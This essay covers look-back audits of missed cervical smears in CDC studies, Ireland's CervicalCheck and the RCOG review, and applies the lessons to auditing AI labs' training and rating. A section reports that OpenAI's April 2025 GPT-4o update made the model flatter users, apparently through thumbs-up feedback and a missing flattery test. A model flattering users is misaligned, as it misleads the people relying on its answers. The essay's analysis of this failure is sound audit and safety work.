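In CDC's review of rereading studies, two laboratories reread both ordinary negative slides and negative slides from women who later had a high-grade abnormality or cancer. The table gives the share of slides on which rereaders found something abnormal.

| Laboratory | Ordinary negatives | Negatives from the five years before a serious diagnosis |
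|---|---|---|
| University hospital | 0.28% | 25.8% |
| State laboratory | 0.7% | 13.6% |

The look-backs found abnormalities about 90 times as often as the ordinary samples did in the first laboratory and 20 times as often in the second. The hospital's ordinary sample even included some slides from high-risk women, which would have raised its rate.

The first column is the share of negative results that were wrong, and the second leaves out every slide that the screeners correctly read as abnormal, so neither is a miss rate.

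A look-back can make screeners' miss rate seem much higher than it is. Suppose 1,000 women have cell changes that will become cancer without treatment, and the brush fails to pick up abnormal cells from 100 of them. Screeners who miss 5% of the other 900 slides will pass 45. If all 145 women with negative results then develop cancer, a look-back at their slides will find abnormal cells on 45, or 31%. The 855 slides that the screeners flagged won't be included, because doctors treated those women.

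Now suppose that a better brush fails to collect abnormal cells from only 20 women. The same screeners miss the abnormal cells on 49 of the other 980 slides, so the look-back covers 69 slides and finds abnormal cells on 49, or 71%. The look-back rate has more than doubled, even though the screeners are no worse and the number of cancers has halved.

Counting doubtful changes raises the look-back rate further. In the smallest study that CDC lists, it rose from 11 of 17 smears to 16.

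### CervicalCheck

Ireland's national screening programme, CervicalCheck, began in 2008. To check quality, it later reviewed 1,482 cases of cervical cancer, 1,296 of them in women it had screened. The HSE reports that the reviewers disagreed with an earlier smear result in 221 cases. CervicalCheck eventually wrote to the women's doctors, but often nobody told the women.

This became public in April 2018, when Vicky Phelan, one of the women, took a case to the High Court. The government asked Gabriel Scally, a public health doctor, to investigate. Scally called the audit's intentions laudable but criticised the programme for not telling the women about it, and found that staff had generally not followed the health service's own policy on disclosure. He found no evidence that the screening itself was deficient, as Ireland's chief medical officer told a parliamentary committee in Oireachtas'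 *Royal College of Obstetricians and Gynaecologists Independent Expert Panel Review* (2019). (The Oireachtas is the Irish parliament.)

The government also asked the Royal College of Obstetricians and Gynaecologists, a British medical body, to reread the slides. Henry Kitchener, who had led the MAVARIC trial, led this review too. It covered 1,659 slides from 1,038 women, almost all of whom had developed cancer. Scottish screeners read the slides first, and a consultant examined any they thought abnormal. If the consultant disagreed with the original result, a second consultant read the slide, and a panel settled any remaining disagreement.

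Cancerworld reports that the review's results differed from CervicalCheck's in 308 cases, or 30%. In 159 of these, the panel concluded that the original result had made the woman's outcome worse, because doctors had missed a chance to prevent the cancer or find it earlier. Twelve of the 159 women had since died, according to Kilkenny Now's *CervicalCheck scandal*. The article's claim that one in three of the women tested received a wrong result is true only of the women in the review, who were fewer than one in 1,000 of the 1.2 million the programme had screened.

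The panel compared its results with England's national audit of cervical cancers. The next table covers slides that screeners had originally called negative, using figures the health minister gave to the Oireachtas.

| Reviewers' reading | Ireland | England |
|---|---|---|
| Negative | 55.1% | 51% |
| Low-grade | almost 15% | around 20% |
| High-grade | 30% | just under 20% |

The Irish and English reviews upheld similar shares of results as negative, but the Irish review found high-grade changes at least 50% more often. The minister nonetheless described the two sets of results as closely alike, and the panel told women that they could have confidence in the programme.

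Irish screeners may have missed more serious abnormalities, or the reviewers may have been stricter, since outsiders read the Irish slides while English laboratories mostly review their own. Even a perfect match would not have meant that the screeners were good, as the example with the two brushes shows. Kitchener's other evidence, that cervical cancer and deaths from it had fallen since the programme began, better supports the programme as a whole, but it is weak evidence about any one laboratory.

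### Reading a slide when you know the outcome

The college's reviewers didn't know the original results, but they knew the women had developed cancer. Because of hindsight bias, a reader with that knowledge will probably look longer at a small cluster of dark cells and be more willing to call it abnormal. Kitchener acknowledged that such a review finds more abnormalities than routine reading does. The college considered hiding the slides in a laboratory's everyday work but decided this wouldn't be feasible.

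CervicalCheck's own audit had the same weakness. Donal Brennan, a professor of gynaecological oncology, said in Medical Independent's *CervicalCheck review ‘poorly planned’* (2018) that the readers should not have known about the cancers. Atherton notes that the Northern Irish rereading also acknowledged this kind of bias.

Some programmes hide the outcome from reviewers. Of the 17 countries and regions HSE surveyed, 11 audited the smears of women with cancer, and three of those 11 hid the diagnosis. Laboratories in Norway mix in two control slides for each case, and British Columbia uses one.

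Controls show how often reviewers find something abnormal on a slide that is probably normal. Let $a$ be the share of slides from women with cancer that reviewers call abnormal, $f$ the share of control slides they call abnormal, and $s$ the share of truly abnormal slides they catch. The true share of abnormal slides among the women with cancer is then

$$q = \frac{a - f}{s - f}$$

If reviewers call 40% of the cancer slides and 10% of the controls abnormal, and they catch every real abnormality, then 33% of the cancer slides (0.30/0.90) are truly abnormal. If they catch only 80% of real abnormalities, the share is 43% (0.30/0.70).

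Even a blinded review is easier than routine screening. With two controls per case, a third of the slides come from women with cancer, and people miss fewer targets when targets are common. The reviewers also know they are in an audit. So a blinded review may still make the original screener look bad for missing something that a colleague would also have missed that day.

English laboratory experts told HSE that blinding reviewers to the outcome would be too much work and wouldn't serve their purpose, which is to learn anything that might explain why a woman developed cancer. Knowing the outcome helps with that. The aim is reasonable, but an unblinded review can't show whether a competent screener would have spotted the abnormality.

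### Whether the screener should have seen it

British reviewers try to make that judgement by giving each slide one of three grades. Cropper (2023), in *The Invasive Cervical Cancer Audit & Disclosure process (England)*, explains them:

- "Satisfactory" means that the reviewer agrees with the original report.
- "Satisfactory with learning points" means that abnormal cells are present, but the reviewer found them only with hindsight. There may be fewer than 50 of them on a liquid-based slide, or they may be small and pale.
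- "Unsatisfactory" means that the abnormality is obvious and the screener should have found it.

The middle grade is hard to apply. At a workshop for reviewers, participants disagreed on most of the cases. Some argued that a screener should have seen any abnormality that a reviewer can see. In one of Cropper's examples, consultants first graded a slide unsatisfactory because it had several abnormal-looking groups of cells. They changed the grade after screeners said they would have called the cells merely reactive.

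That example suggests asking screeners rather than consultants, who mostly see slides that someone has already flagged. But screeners may be lenient towards mistakes they could have made themselves. A blind test with several screeners would avoid both problems.

### Telling the patient

In Ireland, officials and doctors knew something about the women's own care and had not told them. A woman who hasn't been told can't ask questions about the result or decide whether to seek compensation. If she wants to know whether someone should have seen the cells on her slide, hearing that Ireland's overall figures resemble England's doesn't help her. Women who met the college's panel also said that any woman who wants to should be able to go through her report with a health professional, and the panel agreed.

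RTÉ News reported that some women had concerns about their reports. Kitchener told the committee that the college had issued fewer than five supplementary reports because of new information, and had changed its conclusion in two of them.

The laboratories also have a serious argument. In published audits, the review differs from the original reading in 30% to 55% of cancers, so a disagreement alone doesn't show that a screener was negligent. Yet according to Cropper, most patients hear that their test missed an abnormality, and people increasingly base litigation on audit results. HSE feared that legal claims would drive away staff or cost more than the Irish programme could afford. It also said that a Supreme Court ruling, which required "absolute confidence" before a screener reports a slide as normal, had led people to expect perfect accuracy.

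Countries have settled this conflict differently. In British Columbia the law keeps audit results confidential unless they would change a patient's treatment. Norway expects doctors to discuss a serious change of result with the patient, who can then apply to a national compensation scheme. The scheme arranges another independent review, and a laboratory pays at most €10,000. England promises to offer every woman her results, but in a 2015 study cited by HSE, only 53% of the clinicians who responded offered meetings to discuss them. The others mostly said they lacked time, feared causing distress or did not know the guidelines.

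The HSE recommended two separate reviews for Ireland. Any woman with invasive cervical cancer could request a review of her own case and receive all the findings. The programme would also run an audit to train staff, without reporting individual results. This audit would be blinded and anonymous, or confidential if parliament passed a law to protect it. This lets staff discuss mistakes openly, but a woman who doesn't ask for a review learns nothing. The confidential audit seems weaker than the anonymous one because it is hard to justify keeping a known error from the person it harmed. In the anonymous audit, nobody knows whose slide it was.

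### The April 2025 update to GPT-4o

OpenAI released an update on 25 April 2025 that made GPT-4o flatter its users, and began withdrawing it three days later. The case is useful for AI labs because in May OpenAI published an account of what had gone wrong. The table follows the steps in that account.

| Step | What OpenAI reported |
|---|---|
| Training signals | Users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, which can favour agreeable answers, helped to weaken the main signal that had held flattery in check |
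| Automated tests | The results looked good, but no release test measured flattery |
| Trial with some users | Users seemed to like the new version |
| Expert testers | Some felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off |
| Decision | OpenAI released the update because the measurements were favourable |

OpenAI later said the decision was wrong. The testers had been more concerned about changes in tone and style and hadn't specifically reported flattery, though their unease looks like a clear warning in hindsight. Whether OpenAI should have acted on their comments depends partly on how often testers say such things about updates that turn out well.

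Past updates can serve as controls. If testers had expressed similar unease about two of the previous 20 updates, neither of which caused trouble, their comments would have been unusual enough to justify a delay. If they had expressed it about 12 of the 20, acting on every such comment would have delayed most releases.

The lack of a test for flattery is harder to excuse. OpenAI said its staff had been discussing that risk in GPT-4o for some time, so they didn't need hindsight to know it was worth measuring. In the British terms, the testers' vague comments might count as a learning point, and the lack of a test as unsatisfactory.

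### Tracing a failure to its source

The advice for AI labs from here on is an inference from the smear reviews and OpenAI's account.

A lab should decide beforehand which failures will start a look-back, as the US rule does for smears. Serious injury to a user would be one obvious trigger, and the withdrawal of a model another. Suppose a chatbot tells someone that two medicines are safe to take together when they aren't, and the person ends up in hospital. The lab could trace the failure in four steps:

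1. Put the same question many times to stored earlier versions of the model. If version 6 nearly always warns about the combination and version 7 rarely does, the cause probably lies in something that changed between them.
2. Collect the training examples and comparisons about these medicines, including synthetic data.
3. Follow each item through every judgement it received, from the AI grader, the raters and anyone who overruled them.
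4. Train a small model with and without the suspicious items, and see whether the warning disappears when they are included.

The last step matters because a model's answer rarely depends on one label. Thousands of examples may have contributed to the bad advice, whereas a missed slide comes from one woman. The result would still be partial evidence, because a small model may not behave like the large one.

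The third step can reveal disagreements that the final label doesn't show. In a teaching case from the British Association for Cytopathology (BAC, 2025), the first screener passed a slide as negative. A colleague doing a rapid review then suspected slight changes in the gland cells, but the final report described slight changes in the flat cells instead. Someone who read only that report would not know that the readers had disagreed about whether there were abnormal cells and which type they were.

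The trace may also show that no rater was at fault. *NHS Cervical Screening Programme Audit of invasive cervical cancer* (2023) found that about 16% of people of screening age with cervical cancer had never had a screening test, so rereading slides could not explain those cancers. Likewise, the AI grader may have approved every answer about the two medicines with high confidence, so no rater saw them.

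### Rereading old answers blind

An AI lab can run the kind of review that the college found impracticable, because chatbot answers are much easier than glass slides to hide in everyday work. Suppose the trace finds that raters had passed 200 answers about combining medicines. As controls, the lab adds 400 other answers about medicines that were passed in the same weeks. It removes the old verdicts and dates, then spreads all 600 answers through the raters' normal work. Reviewing them takes 20 hours at two minutes each.

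Suppose raters now flag 60 of the 200 suspect answers (30%) and 40 of the 400 controls (10%). By the same formula as for slides, the original raters missed about 44 faults rather than 60 if the current raters catch every fault, and more if they don't. This estimate treats all the controls as sound, which is nearly true when faults are rare. A specialist should then check the flagged answers and a sample of the rest.

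Blinding will not work perfectly if the failure has been in the news, since raters will be watching for dangerous advice about medicines. The controls help because they also concern medicines, so nervous raters will flag more of them too.

The lab can then test whether the original raters should have caught each confirmed fault. In the Netherlands, when a patient with cancer requests a review, ten independent pathologists read her slides without knowing whose they are. A lab could similarly mix each faulty answer into the normal work of ten raters who haven't seen it. If eight of them catch the fault, the original rater probably should have caught it. If only one does, the lab would do better to improve the guidelines or send such answers to specialists.

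Ten readings give only a rough answer, since eight catches out of ten are compatible with a true catch rate from about 49% to 94%. But ten readings of each of the 44 answers would take only about 15 hours, and they would replace an argument about what someone ought to have seen with a measurement. The specialist should also check the original verdicts against the guidelines in force at the time. If the guidelines didn't cover combining medicines, the people who wrote them share the responsibility.

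A look-back is a poor basis for punishing a rater, because it starts from cases that went wrong and leaves out the faults the rater caught. It is better suited to teaching. In Wales, a senior scientist uses audit findings in teaching sessions held every two weeks, and the audit reports don't go back to the original screener.

### What to publish and what to log

English smear reviews have sometimes taken more than a year. An AI lab shouldn't wait that long to warn people who may still be in danger, such as other users who received the same advice about the two medicines. It should also tell the person who was harmed what it finds, even if nothing more can be done for them. The public report can come later, and should give the number of suspect answers and controls, the share of each that raters flagged, how many faults most raters would have caught, and what the lab has changed. Without the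 controls, readers can't tell how much of the result is hindsight.

None of this is possible unless the lab has kept the right records from the start:

- the exact text each rater saw, and the version of the guidelines that applied
- every verdict in order, who or what gave it, how long a person took, and whether that person could see the machine's answer
- the grader's version, prompt and confidence score
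- how the item came to be selected for human review, or why it wasn't
- which datasets and models used the label
- test results, testers' comments and the reasons for each release

Before anyone knows how a release will turn out, testers should record how strongly they oppose it, perhaps on a scale from one to five. After a failure, they may remember their doubts as stronger than they were.

The lab should keep these records for at least as long as anyone uses a model trained on the labels, and probably for several years afterwards, because some harms are discovered late. It also needs to keep the old models and software that can run them. If it deletes doubtful labels from its training data, it should keep a separate copy for investigators. Privacy rules may require it to delete users' conversations, in which case it could keep the verdicts and a version of the conversation rewritten without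 personal details.

Reviewing a missed case also requires people who can still interpret old material. English laboratories stopped using SurePath, a type of liquid-based slide, in 2019, but their reviewers still have to reread old ones. The official guidance, *Reviewing historic SurePath slides*, requires each result to carry a warning that the reviewers no longer read such slides routinely and that nobody should rely on the report for legal purposes. Raters who join an AI lab after its guidelines change will have a similar problem with older answers. The lab should therefore keep worked examples from each version and ask experienced raters to explain them before they leave.
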